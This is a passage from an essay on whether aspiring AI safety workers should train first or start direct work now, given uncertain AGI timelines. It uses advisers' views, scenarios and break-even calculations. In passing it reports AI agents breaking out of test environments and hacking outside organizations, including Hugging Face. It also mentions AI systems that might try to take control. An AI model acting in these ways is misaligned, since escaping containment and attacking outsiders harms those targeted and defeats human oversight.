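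Her aim of equal preparation also needs a justification, which diminishing returns can provide. If the first few hundred person-years solve the most tractable problems, an extra hour achieves more when spent preparing for a neglected date. Without diminishing returns, an hour spent on either of two equally likely dates would have the same expected value, and she would have no reason to prefer the nearer one. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) relied on diminishing returns, uncertainty about dates and an expectation that more people would work on the risks later. He concluded that, all else equal, people should prioritize earlier work and work on risks that might come early. He argued that the world might be investing too little in early AI scenarios, even though he considered them relatively unlikely, because there would be no time to address them later.

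The planner's example is less useful to someone choosing between a job and a doctorate, because it assumes that work for one date is useless for the other and that nobody becomes more productive. In practice, much research on overseeing AI systems would help whether AI came in 10 years or 20. Training can also change the totals. Suppose that 100 of the 500 people train for the first five years and are twice as productive afterwards. By year 10 the group has still done 5,000 person-years of work, because the trained people have made up what they missed. In the second decade it does 6,000 instead of 5,000. If AI had arrived in year 6, the training would have reduced the total work done, but the example excludes that case because it allows only two dates.

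Todd suggested a milder split in his 2023 comment. Given equal chances of AI arriving in under 10 years, after a medium wait or later still, he thought the best allocation of people might be about 70, 15 and 15 percent. He offered these figures as an illustration and did not derive them. The planner's rule, applied to three equally likely dates ten years apart, would assign everyone to the earliest. Todd favored the nearest period for a different reason, because he expected the community to have more influence if AI came soon. Under his split, some people would still build long-term career capital, though fewer than usual.

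The split describes a whole community, so the graduate cannot use it alone to decide whether she belongs in the 70 percent or the 30. Her choice also depends on what everyone else is doing. Ord believes that people already working on AI risk are hedging strongly against an early arrival, and he suspects that some are betting on it, though he admits that the full range of their work is hard to see. If he is right, the next person to join might do more good by preparing for a later date, even if Todd's proportions are correct.

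### People who have acted on the argument

80,000 Hours moved most of its new effort to AGI in 2025 and gave a reason that did not depend on exactly when AGI would arrive. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) described a period in which people could influence AGI before governments and companies settled its laws and norms. That period could end well before AGI arrives.

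By November 2026, the most urgent version of the case left almost no time for training. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) suggested early 2028 as a possible median for superintelligence if nobody slowed development. He relied heavily on a report by METR, an independent evaluator, about how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. He thought most nontechnical people in AI safety were pursuing plans unlikely to produce results within 6 to 12 months, and that they should probably work instead for a pause or much slower development by persuading AI companies or lobbying California's government. He would add federal lobbying if there were an incident about ten times as severe as the one in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. He favored having technical people outside the companies measure AI progress and investigate incidents, with some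 others continuing to work on alignment.

A doctorate makes no sense on that schedule, and neither does a two-year fellowship taken mainly for what it leads to. But the schedule also favors people who already have career capital, because company leaders and state officials are more likely to listen to someone they know. Jurkovic had written in 2024 that outsiders without much financial, social or intellectual capital would have little influence over events. A new graduate who accepts his forecast might therefore do best to support an experienced campaigner's work or take on tasks that an established team needs done immediately.

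Other people have acted on the argument while giving up much less. In *Pulling the Fire Alarm* (2026), a software engineer describes having considered a move for more than three years. Then the engineer's employer told them to stop writing code by hand, an AI model solved a well-known mathematical problem, and another broke out of its test environment and hacked an outside organization. The engineer decided to quadruple some modest donations and look into starting a local chapter of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, while protecting their health, friendships and job. Someone who uses only spare time and money gives up very little if transformative AI comes late.

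A full-time job can also limit the harm from a wrong decision if it includes good training. In *Reflections on AISI*, a research leader at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, says this is an especially good time for many technical people to work in government because public and official discussion of AI is shifting. The research leader adds that people early in their careers can do advanced safety research there with mentoring from world-class researchers. The research leader was recruiting and had reason to make the institute sound attractive. But a graduate who received such an offer could contribute at once and would still be better trained if transformative AI took another twenty years to arrive.

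## The case for building career capital first

Few beginners get an offer that combines useful work with training from world-class researchers. *The career and the community* advises most members of the effective altruism movement to spend at least their first few years building career capital, and to worry less about doing good immediately. It suggests, with great uncertainty, that people who first built a career elsewhere could plausibly be more than ten times as valuable in direct work as they were on graduating. The essay was written in 2019, when forecasts put transformative AI much further away. Anyone who makes the case today has to explain why it still holds if transformative AI may be only a few years away.

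### How output changes with age

80,000 Hours claims, based on research into pay, creative work and business, that most people get much better at their work as they get older. It cites a large study of US workers by Fatih Guvenen and colleagues, in which average earnings peaked at around age 50 and rose by about 127 percent between 25 and 55. For science and the arts, it relies mainly on a 1988 review by the psychologist Dean Simonton, who found that the age of peak output varied widely between fields. The guide's rough figures are below, with the wait they would imply for the 22-year-old graduate.

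| Field | Age | Years away at 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical physics, pure mathematics, lyric poetry | About 30 | 8 |
| Psychology, chemistry | About 40 | 18 |
| Medicine, history, philosophy, novel writing | About 50 | 28 |
| Chief executives of large US companies | 55 | 33 |
| First-term US presidents | 55 | 33 |

The last two rows give the average ages of people in those posts, so they show roughly how long it takes to get there, not when people do their best work. The peak age in science may be rising. Benjamin Jones and colleagues found that scientists did their Nobel Prize-winning research six years later in life, on average, at the end of the twentieth century than at its beginning. Experience also seems to help entrepreneurs. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found that a founder aged 50 was about twice as likely as one aged 30 to achieve a successful exit, such as a profitable sale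 of the company.

These studies are good evidence that the graduate will be more productive at 45 than at 22. They are much weaker evidence that she should put off direct work, because most of the people in them improved while doing their jobs. A safety researcher who starts now will also gain experience. To justify the doctorate, the graduate would need to know that she would improve faster there than in the job, and she cannot learn that from average ages. The comparison of founders is also weakened by the fact that people who start companies at 50 may differ from those who start at 30 in wealth or ambition as well as experience.

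The averages are also less relevant if transformative AI is five years away. The graduate would then be 27, younger than every age in the table. She could still improve a lot by then, since growth is fastest at the start of a career. 80,000 Hours cites US government figures in which earnings grew 3.3 percent a year between ages 25 and 34, 1.9 percent a year over the next decade and hardly at all in the decade after that. Workers with bachelor's degrees had the fastest growth, at 9.2 percent a year between 18 and 24. Even at that rate, the graduate's pay would rise by about 55 percent in five years, well short of the doubling in the lifetime figures. Pay is an imperfect measure of useful work, but only unusually good training could give her most of a career's improvement in so short a time.

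Researchers disagree about how much practice matters. The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson concluded that outstanding performance in fields such as chess, music and science usually takes 10 to 30 years of focused practice. A later analysis that pooled many studies found that such practice explained little of the difference in performance between people in the professions. Ericsson replied that few professionals practice in the way he meant.

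AI safety is also too young for anyone to have measured the age at which people in it do their best work. 80,000 Hours acknowledges in a note that people reach the forefront of a new field faster, because there is less expertise to acquire. Todd, for example, started working full-time on 80,000 Hours straight after university. But young leaders don't prove that people in AI safety peak early, because a field that has mostly recruited young people will have young leaders even if its members would do better work at 50. The evidence on age is therefore more useful to someone heading for management or politics, where success depends partly on contacts built over decades, than to someone hoping to do technical safety research.

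### A beginner may have little to lose by waiting

As Lawsen argued about doctorates, the years the graduate would spend training are the ones in which she would contribute least. If she could do little in those years anyway, she would lose little by training even if AI arrived early, and she could be far more useful if it arrived late. One student compared the options using made-up numbers and found that building career capital came out ahead even at 80 percent confidence in an early arrival.

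*The career and the community* adds that new graduates cost an employer money and take up their supervisors' time. If graduates trained elsewhere first, the most productive people in the field could spend less time supervising, and employers could judge applicants by their past work. The essay also argues that most of the best mentors were outside the movement. Someone who wanted to learn operations, for example, might do best at a startup run by an experienced founder.

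People who try to start AI safety work right away may not get to do it. In *stop applying and get to work*, someone who began moving into AI safety full-time in March 2025 describes prioritizing job and fellowship applications for about seven months and becoming discouraged. The writer now advises people who can motivate themselves and have enough money to fall back on to find out what needs doing and do it without waiting for a position. A new graduate with student debt may have to build up savings before she can follow that advice.

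The argument can exaggerate what training adds. Suppose the graduate would do one unit of useful work in her first year, four units a year after five years in the job, and five units a year after the doctorate. With the doctorate, she would be five times as productive at 27 as at 22, but only 25 percent more productive than if she had taken the job. The tenfold estimate in *The career and the community* has the same weakness, because it compares an experienced person with a new graduate, and a person who went straight into direct work would have become experienced too.

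The trained person also has to use what she has learned before AI can do the same work. The essay favors building career capital but concedes that many people keep accumulating it and never turn to their real goals. 80,000 Hours suggests that anyone who takes a detour should stay involved in small ways, such as attending conferences, volunteering or donating 1 percent of their income. Those habits take little time or money, but they don't guarantee that someone will leave a comfortable, well-paid job.

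### Being in place for the decisive moments

A more recent version of the case accepts that transformative AI may come soon. Because 80,000 Hours expects the most important decisions to come with deployment and treaties, it advises people to get into the best position they can before then. On this view, someone with five years left should spend much of that time preparing for the last part.

In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Todd suggested that people ask when their own impact will peak, not just when AGI will arrive. He thought that people focused on AI would probably have the most impact in the years immediately before and after AGI. If change were slow, there could still be useful things to do 10 or 15 years later. He therefore thought everyone should plan their careers over at least five or ten years, even if they expect AGI in three.

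Ajeya Cotra, who assesses AI risks at METR, calls a similar period "crunch time". The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* describes it as a potentially short window that opens as AI increasingly speeds up its own development. A few people with the right knowledge and access could matter a great deal then. Buck Shlegeris, a leader of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives an example in *Ten people on the inside*. He imagines an AI company that does not take misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend) very seriously but employs ten people who do.

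Buck Shlegeris (2023) set out his own plan for such a period in *A freshman year during the AI midgame*, which divided the development of AI into stages. He wrote that the early game had just ended, because AI had become a mainstream interest. In the midgame, companies would build systems they did not expect to be transformative, and alignment research would mostly be practice for later. In the endgame, companies would believe they were about to build transformative systems that might try to take control.

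For planning, he assumed in April 2023 that the midgame would last four years and the endgame three. On that schedule, the midgame would end in about April 2027, and AI would have changed the world beyond recognition by about April 2030. The four years were deliberately cautious, because his median estimate for the midgame was longer. He expected the endgame to last about three years.

He decided to treat the next year like the first of four years of college. Each month was about 2 percent of the four years, which was too much to waste but small enough to leave room to learn and explore. He planned to put about 70 percent of his effort into succeeding at his current work and about 20 percent into learning things with no immediate benefit, such as how generative models work. He also planned some preparation for the endgame, including asking people at AI companies whether his ideas about it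 made sense.

By then, he hoped to have expertise that an AI company would urgently need. For example, a company that lets AI systems make large numbers of decisions might be able to check only about 0.1 percent of them. Someone who had spent four years working out which ones to check would be a valuable hire. Deep knowledge of a topic would also prepare him to lead a research group of AI systems. He had assumed that most of his impact would come in the midgame, but became less sure as he made the plan.

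The plan is a better argument for steady investment than for postponing direct work. Shlegeris was 29, already helped to run a research organization, and planned to spend most of his effort on its research. The graduate could divide her time more like he did in the junior job than in the doctorate, unless her thesis was itself useful safety research.

Shlegeris does not appear to have published new dates. Just before the third year of his imaginary degree, a colleague at Redwood commented that this stage felt slightly too late. But the colleague's median estimate for the arrival of AI that was clearly transformative, or nearly so, was by then only about four years away, and they were less certain that newcomers should think of themselves as first-year students. They still thought the advice against feeling rushed was relevant, at least while transformative AI seemed most likely to be more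 than four years away.

In April 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) raised its estimate of the chance of full automation of AI R&D by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30 percent. On Shlegeris's original dates, a person who joined the field in December 2026 would have four months of midgame left. If she started a doctorate then, she would not finish it before the endgame was over.

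Those dates may also be the wrong ones to watch. A commenter on *A freshman year during the AI midgame* objected that Shlegeris had defined his stages mostly by what people believed, when a company might wrongly think it was close to transformative AI, or be close without knowing it. Shlegeris agreed that he cared about the reality, but expected beliefs to follow it fairly well. In his interview, Todd said people at Anthropic and OpenAI expected to automate AI R&D within about one to four years. By Shlegeris's definition, the endgame may therefore have begun already, even if the companies turn out to be too optimistic.

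Preparing for the decisive moments cannot replace all the work that comes before them. *"Endgame Safety" for AGI* argues that researchers will have very little time by then, because a less careful developer may deploy AGI if they delay. Conceptual research is especially hard to speed up by adding people, and persuading others of its results could take years more, particularly if the results are counterintuitive. A well-trained person who joined at the end could do little to make up for research that nobody had started.

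She might also arrive too late to get a job. The ten concerned employees in Shlegeris's example already work at the company and know its systems, and their colleagues have had time to decide whether to trust them. If that kind of access matters most, the surest way to get it may be to take a relevant job early and learn there.

### Careers that take decades

Senior posts in government and research are harder to reach quickly. 80,000 Hours points out that careers in politics and management take the longest to peak, partly because they depend on connections. The US Congress elected in 2022 had 37 members in their thirties and 150 in their sixties. Adjusted for population, Americans in their sixties were more than four times as likely to be members as those in their thirties. Few people reach Congress in their twenties, though these figures somewhat exaggerate how long it takes, because they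 include members who first won their seats when they were much younger.

A person with the right background can make a new organization effective from the start. *The career and the community* describes the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank founded in 2019, as promising largely because Jason Matheny and his team had excellent networks and credentials and knew how US politics worked. Nobody could acquire those in the few months before a treaty negotiation. If the critical decisions come in 15 years, nobody who cares about AI risk will hold a senior post unless some start working towards one now.

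Transformative AI may also arrive before someone building career capital reaches an influential post. Suppose the post takes twelve years to reach and gives its holder ten times the influence of a junior official. If transformative AI arrives in year eight, she never gets that influence, and if her earlier jobs gave her none, her preparation is of no use when the decisions are made. Had she spent those eight years in useful direct work, she would have contributed something in each of them.

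That makes the argument strongest for people who are already close to senior positions. Many of those who will hold senior government posts in 2030 are probably well into their careers, and an official who is two years from such a post may have good reason to stay. The graduate would need to expect transformative AI to arrive much later, or accept a considerable risk that she would not reach such a post in time.

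Some careers, though, let people do useful work before they reach senior posts. Rashida Polk, the former nurse, was far from the top of government when she worked on congressional hearings, although she brought long experience from another profession. A graduate who wants a senior post could therefore look for junior jobs that would let her work on AI questions from the start, so that her early years would be useful even if she never rose further.

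*The career and the community* suggests treating the first years of a career as a test. It would be hard to tell a student to gamble her career on becoming a senior executive at the World Bank, but after a couple of years she would know much better whether she had a chance. If she didn't, she could try another field or apply for direct work. A two-year test would take up only 5 percent of a forty-year career, but 40 percent of the time left if transformative AI were five years away.

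### The harm that pressure can do

Shlegeris chose a slower pace partly because he had spent much of the previous year feeling exhausted and rushed, and guessed that this had made him less productive. If he was right, hurrying too much can reduce how much useful work a person does, even when transformative AI is close.

Pressure may be harder on people who have not yet found work that suits them. One person started a doctorate at 23 before they were ready, felt burnt out within months and left to work in hospitality for just under a year. That job restored enough of their confidence to start a more suitable doctorate, and they got their first policy job at 30. Another person left university unemployed and feeling worthless, and found that contact with effective altruism made this worse. A temporary job at a printer manufacturer helped, where colleagues were patient and they were productive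 by the third day. It took them seven more years to find a job they were really happy with. Neither the hospitality job nor the printer job gave them much to show an AI safety employer, but both people thought the time had helped them recover.

*The career and the community* attributes some of the pressure to the movement's social life. The people who give out money and advice often work at the movement's organizations, and young members admire them and want to stay close to them. Jobs there become a mark of status, so a rejection can feel like a judgment on the applicant's worth. The essay says people should feel welcome even if their attempts to do good achieve little, because otherwise they would be afraid to take risks.

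Advice to act at once can also come from people who are freer to follow it than those they advise. In the comments on *A freshman year during the AI midgame*, a first-year student who was not optimistic about the future asked how to spend their time. One commenter recommended campaigning for a global moratorium on AGI. The commenter was doing this too, but was 42 and financially independent, and acknowledged that the advice might not suit everyone. A student who gave up their studies to campaign would take a much larger personal risk.

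A slower route can still end in disappointment, as it did for the philosophy graduate who trained for AI policy before applying. People can also slow down without leaving direct work. Shlegeris kept doing research while setting aside a fifth of his effort for learning, and the graduate with an offer from the small safety organization could ask for a similar arrangement before accepting.

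## The case for letting personal fit and career stage decide

The graduate's chances of getting such an arrangement would depend on her employer and her own abilities, neither of which has much to do with when AGI arrives. Some advisers think most of her decision depends on similar factors, so they would have her spend less time on forecasts and more time finding out where she is likely to do well.

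### Differences in fit and differences in dates

Lawsen made this argument in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*. He thought AGI forecasts were so unreliable that people should spread their probabilities over an even wider range of dates than the forecasts do, which makes planning around one date less sensible. Personal fit can vary a great deal even between two PhDs in the same subject, because supervisors differ in how much direction they give and research groups differ in how much their members work together. He expected that finding the right path could easily matter more than matching a path to the median forecast.

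80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* treats personal fit as a multiplier, so someone twice as good as the typical researcher does as much good as a typical worker in a job with twice the impact. It cites a study of leaders in several fields, in which the top tenth made about half of all contributions and the bottom half made about 15 percent. An average member of the top group contributed roughly 17 times as much as an average member of the bottom group. In Lawsen's calculation, a six-year delay reduced a career's value by a little over half. If the graduate's two offers differed in fit by a factor anywhere near 17, the forecast would hardly matter to the choice.

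Her two options probably differ by much less. The study compared different people, whereas she is one person choosing between two places that call for many of the same talents. Luck also accounts for some of the gap the study found, as when one of two equally skilled researchers happens to pick an easier problem.

She also can't know her fit in advance. 80,000 Hours reports that even the best hiring tests have a correlation of only about 0.4 with later performance, so if she scored one standard deviation above average, the best guess is that she would perform just 0.4 standard deviations above average. Her estimate of her own fit may be almost as unreliable as a forecast of AGI, but she can improve it without a large commitment. 80,000 Hours suggests a few hours of reading, then conversations with people in the field, then a project of one to four weeks, and only then an internship or a degree.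 Applying for jobs is also a test, since employers have seen many beginners succeed or fail. She would probably learn more from these steps than from a month of reading about timelines.

Todd's own career suggests a limit to the argument. In 2016 he published a short call for people to work on AI, but he kept building the effective altruism movement because it suited his skills better and AI's future was still very uncertain. Many people who moved into AI at that time now hold senior posts in nonprofits, research teams and governments. Todd told 80,000 Hours that, in hindsight, he almost wishes he had done the same. He has since moved toward AI himself because shorter timelines strengthened the case for it.

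### A higher standard for long training

One reader of Lawsen's post agreed that fit was important but argued that timelines still mattered. Most forecasts had shortened in the previous few years, so the reader thought the ideal number of people doing doctorates had very plausibly fallen, and that anyone considering one should have to meet a higher "personal fit bar." The reader also suspected that the post would push more people into doctorates, because many had been hesitating due to short timelines.

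Lawsen replied that they probably disagreed somewhat about how far the ideal number had moved, but he thought they disagreed more about the method. He thought that deciding what fraction of a community should do what, and then filling the places, was usually a poor way to allocate talent, though he admitted that he had not argued for this. One reason to share his doubt is that a central planner would have to know everyone's fit, which employers struggle to judge even for a single vacancy.

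But people can apply a higher standard to themselves without a planner. Suppose training is worthwhile under long timelines if it doubles a person's later output, but has to triple that output under shorter ones. Someone who expects to become five times as productive should train in either case, while someone who expects a 50% increase shouldn't train in either. Only people who expect to become between two and three times as productive should change their plans. For everyone else, Lawsen is right that the forecast makes little difference.

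The size of that middle group depends on where forecasts start and how far they move. Todd, commenting on the same post, thought that a change in someone's median from 25 years to 20 would have little effect on the decision, but that the probability of AGI within ten years could matter a lot.

### Todd's three scenarios

By 2026, Todd was organizing his advice around three scenarios, which he described to both 80,000 Hours and The Cognitive Revolution.

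| Scenario | Automated AI R&D | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Within one to four years | AGI perhaps in 2028 to 2030 |
| Medium | Early 2030s | Very powerful AI by the end of the 2030s |
| Plateau | Not with current methods | A stall that could last several decades |

In the early scenario, people at the leading companies are right about their own progress, and automated researchers then fit years of progress into a year or less. Powerful AI arrives before most jobs are automated and before capable robots exist, so a chaotic period of deployment follows.

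The medium scenario assumes the same people are too optimistic. In the late 2020s, AI companies use up the spare capacity of existing chip factories and have to wait for new ones. If better software isn't enough to set off a sudden acceleration, building far more chips could still produce one over three to ten years.

AI progress would plateau if larger systems became too expensive for the revenue they brought in. Further progress would then require a new approach, or an economy that had grown enough to pay for more computing power. Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that this seemed increasingly unlikely and that he would not bet on it, but he could see how it might happen. AI companies can keep scaling at the current rate until about 2028 and more slowly until about 2032. If they have not automated AI R&D by then, the last obstacles might be very hard to overcome.

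Todd does not give each scenario a percentage. He cites Clark's forecast for the end of 2028, which would make the early scenario more likely than the other two combined. But Todd regards it as the view of people inside the companies and plans for the possibility that they are wrong.

Building career capital and exploring different kinds of work are more valuable when there is more time before transformative AI arrives. Todd weighed the view that everyone should act as if the early scenario were true against the view that students should build their influence for a later one. He averaged the two and advised most people to aim for a date somewhat later than the early scenario.

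Comparing two trends can answer his question about when a person's impact will peak. A person's ability to help rises with experience, while he expects the leverage of AI work to fall as more people take it up. He put the best year where the two curves cross, or more exactly, when the yearly gain in ability no longer makes up for the yearly loss of leverage. Suppose leverage falls by 20 percent a year, so ability must grow by 25 percent a year to keep pace. If the graduate improves by 60 percent in her first year, then by 50, 40, 30 and 20 percent, her impact peaks after four years. A senior official who improves by 5 percent a year is already at her peak. The two can therefore agree about AI and still have good reason to aim for different dates.

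Todd suggests that younger people lean toward the medium scenario, and that established people can concentrate on the early one because they have less career capital left to gain. Delaney divides people similarly in *What timelines to act on*, with staff at AI companies and in key government posts at one end and high school students at the other. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) also distinguishes people by their resources. It finds it plausible that well-informed researchers and policymakers who can act at once should prepare for automated AI R&D by the end of 2027. It argues that funders would do better to prepare for about 2035, because organizations that can spend large sums well take years to build.

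Age is only a rough guide. A 45-year-old who changes fields may improve as fast as a new graduate, and some graduates may already have a skill that a team needs now. Young people may also underestimate what they could do soon. A commenter on *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* had heard many of them say they chose a doctorate because they would have no impact if timelines were short. The commenter thought this drastically underestimated their potential, especially outside research, in governance or outreach.

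### How one person can hedge

The post gives newcomers a method for choosing among scenarios. The reader writes down how likely she thinks AGI is in 2027, 2032 and 2042, though anyone using the method now would have to revise those dates. For each date, she writes the plan she would follow if she were certain of it, estimates how much good that plan would do, and multiplies the estimate by the date's probability. She then pursues the argmax, the plan with the highest result. The post responds to people who adopt short timelines and drop everything, often before they have enough experience to achieve much in the time they think is left.

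The method can overlook a plan that is fairly good in every scenario. The example below uses invented scores and treats Todd's three scenarios as equally likely.

| Plan | Early | Medium | Plateau | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join an urgent campaign | 9 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Rise through the civil service, with no AI work at first | 0 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Take a junior AI policy job with good training | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

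The junior job is not the best plan for any one scenario, so someone who wrote down only her best plan for each date would leave it out, even though it has the highest average. The post allows for blended plans, mainly for people who dislike the risk of achieving nothing. In this example, the blended plan is best even for someone who cares only about the average.

That result depends on the job being useful in itself. If it were too junior to affect any decision and taught her too little to help her later career, it might score 2, 2 and 3, making it the worst of the three plans. Hedges often fail this way. A person who divides her week between campaigning and research may have too little research experience to publish and be away from campaigning too often for anyone to rely on her. She would do better to pick one, even at random.

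She can also hedge without dividing her effort. In SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era*, Todd recommends having a plan A, which is the best guess, a plan B of nearby alternatives, and a plan Z for when everything goes wrong, such as returning to an old job or moving in with a friend. She works only on plan A until she has reason to switch. If plan Z looks unbearable, she may need a different plan A that first puts her in a position to take risks. This hedge works only if she learns in time that she should switch. Another commenter on the argmax post pointed out that frequently revisiting a plan doesn't help much if following it produces little new evidence.

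### How a community can hedge

A community can prepare for several scenarios while each member specializes fully in one. For example, an official can work on the early scenario and a graduate can train for the medium one. Diminishing returns are another reason to spread people across scenarios.

*Personal fit*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, notes that when people can coordinate, someone may do more good in a job that suits her less. Suppose one of two friends is a slightly better researcher than the other but is also the only one who could run an organization. The pair will probably achieve more if she runs it and her friend does the research. Similarly, an official who would also make a good professor might stay in government because few other people could be useful there within two years.

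Communities can also spread themselves too thin. If three projects each need eight people to succeed, a group of twelve that puts four on each will fail at all of them. But a group can't always start with the early scenario and turn to the others later. Forethought notes that work on the early scenario builds a research community that can take up other problems afterwards, but that some strategies take so long to produce results that they need to start now, such as supporting politicians in junior offices and developing an AI safety field in China.

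Nobody assigns people to scenarios, so how they are spread across them depends on individual choices. The argmax post asks readers to consider what would happen if everyone followed its method. One commenter answered that if newcomers all left to do doctorates, the field would produce less research in the meantime, and mainstream AI researchers would have less to engage with. Individuals can take this into account without a planner, as long as they have some idea of what others are doing.

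### When the job is also the training

Some people may not have to choose between immediate impact and learning, because one option is better for both. 80,000 Hours holds that the fastest way to prepare is usually to do something as close as possible to the work itself. It cites research on expertise, which finds that almost every expert had a great mentor and that clear feedback is important. A job can provide mentorship and feedback that a degree may lack. Lauren Kuhns pursued a doctorate in psychology despite doubts about whether it was right for her. She left academia as soon as she finished and found that the degree did little to help her get the jobs she wanted.

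Ziegler and Polk are the guide's main success stories, and an organization that gives this advice will tend to remember the people for whom it worked. Ziegler and Polk also both already had useful skills or experience.

The claim is most convincing for research engineering on an established team, where a beginner quickly finds out whether her code works and colleagues can explain why it doesn't. It also fits junior policy work, because much of what a newcomer needs to know is how a particular office makes decisions. In communications, a person can practice by publishing, and the articles may be useful in themselves.

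This argument is less convincing for research done alone. An independent researcher who commented on Lawsen's post had avoided a doctorate, partly because industry paid better. Without one, the researcher found it hard to learn rigorous methods and meet academics, and worried that a lack of credibility would hinder later plans. The researcher still thought the choice worthwhile because it left them free to learn only the skills that alignment needed.

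For management and operations, the best training may be the same kind of work somewhere else, as Kate found when she returned to business. Policy careers can develop this way too. Jess Whittlestone studied philosophy at Oxford, worked on evidence-based policy at the Behavioural Insights Team and then moved into AI ethics and policy. She later headed the AI policy team at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Other jobs, such as lawyer and most professorships, require a particular degree, however much people might learn on the job.

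The graduate can build career capital and work on AI safety at the same time only if the small safety organization would teach her, and its staff might have little time for that. Before she accepts a job there, she could ask its last two junior hires who reviews their work, how often, and what they have learned to do since they arrived.

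## How the chance of early transformative AI discounts career investment

If the junior hires' answers disappointed her, the graduate would have to work out the doctorate's break-even boost, which is how much it must raise her later yearly output to make up for the five years she spends training. To find it, she would divide the work she gives up while training by the work she would otherwise do afterward. If she gives up one year of work out of five, training has to raise her output in the other four by a quarter.

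### A known number of years

Suppose she knows that transformative AI will arrive in exactly H years, that nothing she does after that will matter, and that without training she would do the same amount of useful work every year. If she spends the first d years training and does no useful work in that time, she has H − d years left. To make up for the lost years, she has to do H/(H − d) times as much work in each remaining year as she would have done without training. The break-even boost is therefore H/(H − d) − 1.

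For H = 5 and d = 1, the required gain is 25 percent. The 30 percent gain in the 80,000 Hours example narrowly exceeds this, giving the equivalent of 5.2 years of work instead of 5. With a 20 percent gain, she would do only 4.8 years' worth and should have started work at once.

The increase in output needed to justify training grows much faster than the length of the training. With five years left, two years of training must raise output by 67 percent, three years by 150 percent and four years by 400 percent. Five years of training can never be justified, because no time would be left to work. With forty years left, the same five years of training would need to raise output by only 14 percent.

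Averaging an early and a late horizon, as 80,000 Hours suggests, gives the right answer if the training would end by the early date. With equal chances of 5 and 20 years, the average is 12.5 years, and five years of training must raise annual output by 67 percent to break even. If the early date is only three years away, the averaged horizon gives 77 percent when the true figure is 53 percent, because it counts five years of lost work in both cases, though only three could be lost in the early one.

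According to a note in the guide, some years may matter more than others, perhaps because opportunities disappear or a turning point is close. If the last of five years counted four times as much as each of the others, she would lose one of eight units of work by training in the first year. She would need a boost of 14 percent, instead of 25, to make up for it.

### An unknown date

Treating a median forecast for AI's arrival as a fixed date can greatly overstate the loss from delay. This problem came up in the comments on tlevin (2022), *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, where one commenter estimated that starting a policy career a year late would lose 10 to 20 percent of its lifetime impact. The estimate assumed about 20 years until AI and four promotions in that time, each roughly tripling the person's impact. A late start would then remove the last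 and most senior year, which would have more impact than all the early years combined.

Another commenter replied that this works only if AI is certain to arrive in year 20. For most people, 20 years was a median estimate, so there was a 50 percent chance that the career would continue past then, when the person would be most productive. The commenter replaced the fixed date with a 5 percent chance of AI each year and let productivity grow by 30 percent a year, up to 100 times its starting level. A year's delay then reduced lifetime impact by 6.6 percent, so a year spent training or looking for a better path would be worthwhile if it improved the rest of the career by about 7 percent.

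The hazard rate in this model is the chance that transformative AI arrives in a given year if it has not already arrived. If the hazard rate is constant at r, the chance that AI has not arrived after t years is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. The model weights each future year of work by the chance that AI has not arrived by then. These weights add up to 1/r over all future years, so a hazard rate of 0.1 gives the graduate ten expected years of work before AI arrives.

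Now suppose she trains for d years first. She can use the training only if AI has not arrived by the time she finishes, which has probability e^(−rd). If it hasn't, the hazard rate is the same as before, so she can again expect 1/r years of work. Her expected working time therefore falls from 1/r to e^(−rd)/r years. To compensate, her yearly output must be e^(rd) times as high, a break-even boost of e^(rd) − 1.

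A median is easier to think about than a hazard rate. If the median is m years, r is about 0.693/m and e^(rd) equals 2^(d/m), so the output she needs doubles with every m years of training. With a median of four years, the chance of AI arriving in any one year is about 16 percent. One year of training then requires 2^(1/4), or 1.19 times her normal output, and five years require 2^(5/4), or 2.38 times.

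| Length of training | Boost needed, 4-year median | 10-year median | 20-year median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 19% | 7% | 4% |
| 2 years | 41% | 15% | 7% |
| 5 years | 138% | 41% | 19% |

If she had treated the four-year median as a deadline, one year of training would have needed a boost of 33 percent, and no boost could have justified five years. The hazard model requires a smaller boost because AI may take longer than the median, and she can expect an average of 5.8 years of work.

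These figures also don't account for retirement. If the median is ten years and she stops work after 40 years, the boost she needs from five years of training rises from 41 to 45 percent. With a four-year median, it barely changes, because transformative AI would almost certainly arrive before she retired.

### What she gives up while training

So far we have assumed that the graduate produces nothing during her training, which is too pessimistic for many doctorates. In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines*, Lawsen pointed to Alex Turner's thesis and to a paper that Collin Burns wrote in the second year of his doctorate. If the graduate produces a fraction f of her normal output while she trains, she gives up the remaining 1 − f. The work she would do afterward without the boost is unchanged, so the required boost shrinks to (1 − f)(e^(rd) − 1). With a four-year median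 and f = 0.5, five years of training require a boost of 69 percent instead of 138.

The timing of her output also matters. The first year or two of an American doctorate often consists largely of classes. Suppose she does no useful research for two years and then produces five-sixths of her normal output for three. Her average is still half her normal output, but she now needs a boost of 81 percent, because the years without research are the ones most likely to fall before transformative AI.

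AI may also change f. According to *Training in the Age of AI*, an economic model of careers, juniors throughout the economy do menial tasks in exchange for training, and AI is taking over a growing share of these tasks. A student whose main contribution would have been running routine experiments for her supervisor may therefore contribute less than earlier students did. But the same change would reduce what a beginner could do in a junior job, so it would not necessarily make the doctorate look worse.

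The constant-output assumption also undervalues training because the years she gives up are her most junior and least productive. In the earlier example, her output in the job rises from one unit a year to four over five years, compared with five units a year after the doctorate. Suppose her output in the job rises steadily and then stays at four. With a ten-year median, the doctorate has to raise her later output by 25 percent to match the job, which is exactly what it does in the example. With a four-year median, it has to raise her later output by 79 percent, to about seven units a year, so the job is clearly better.

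### When a year of work now is worth more than a year later

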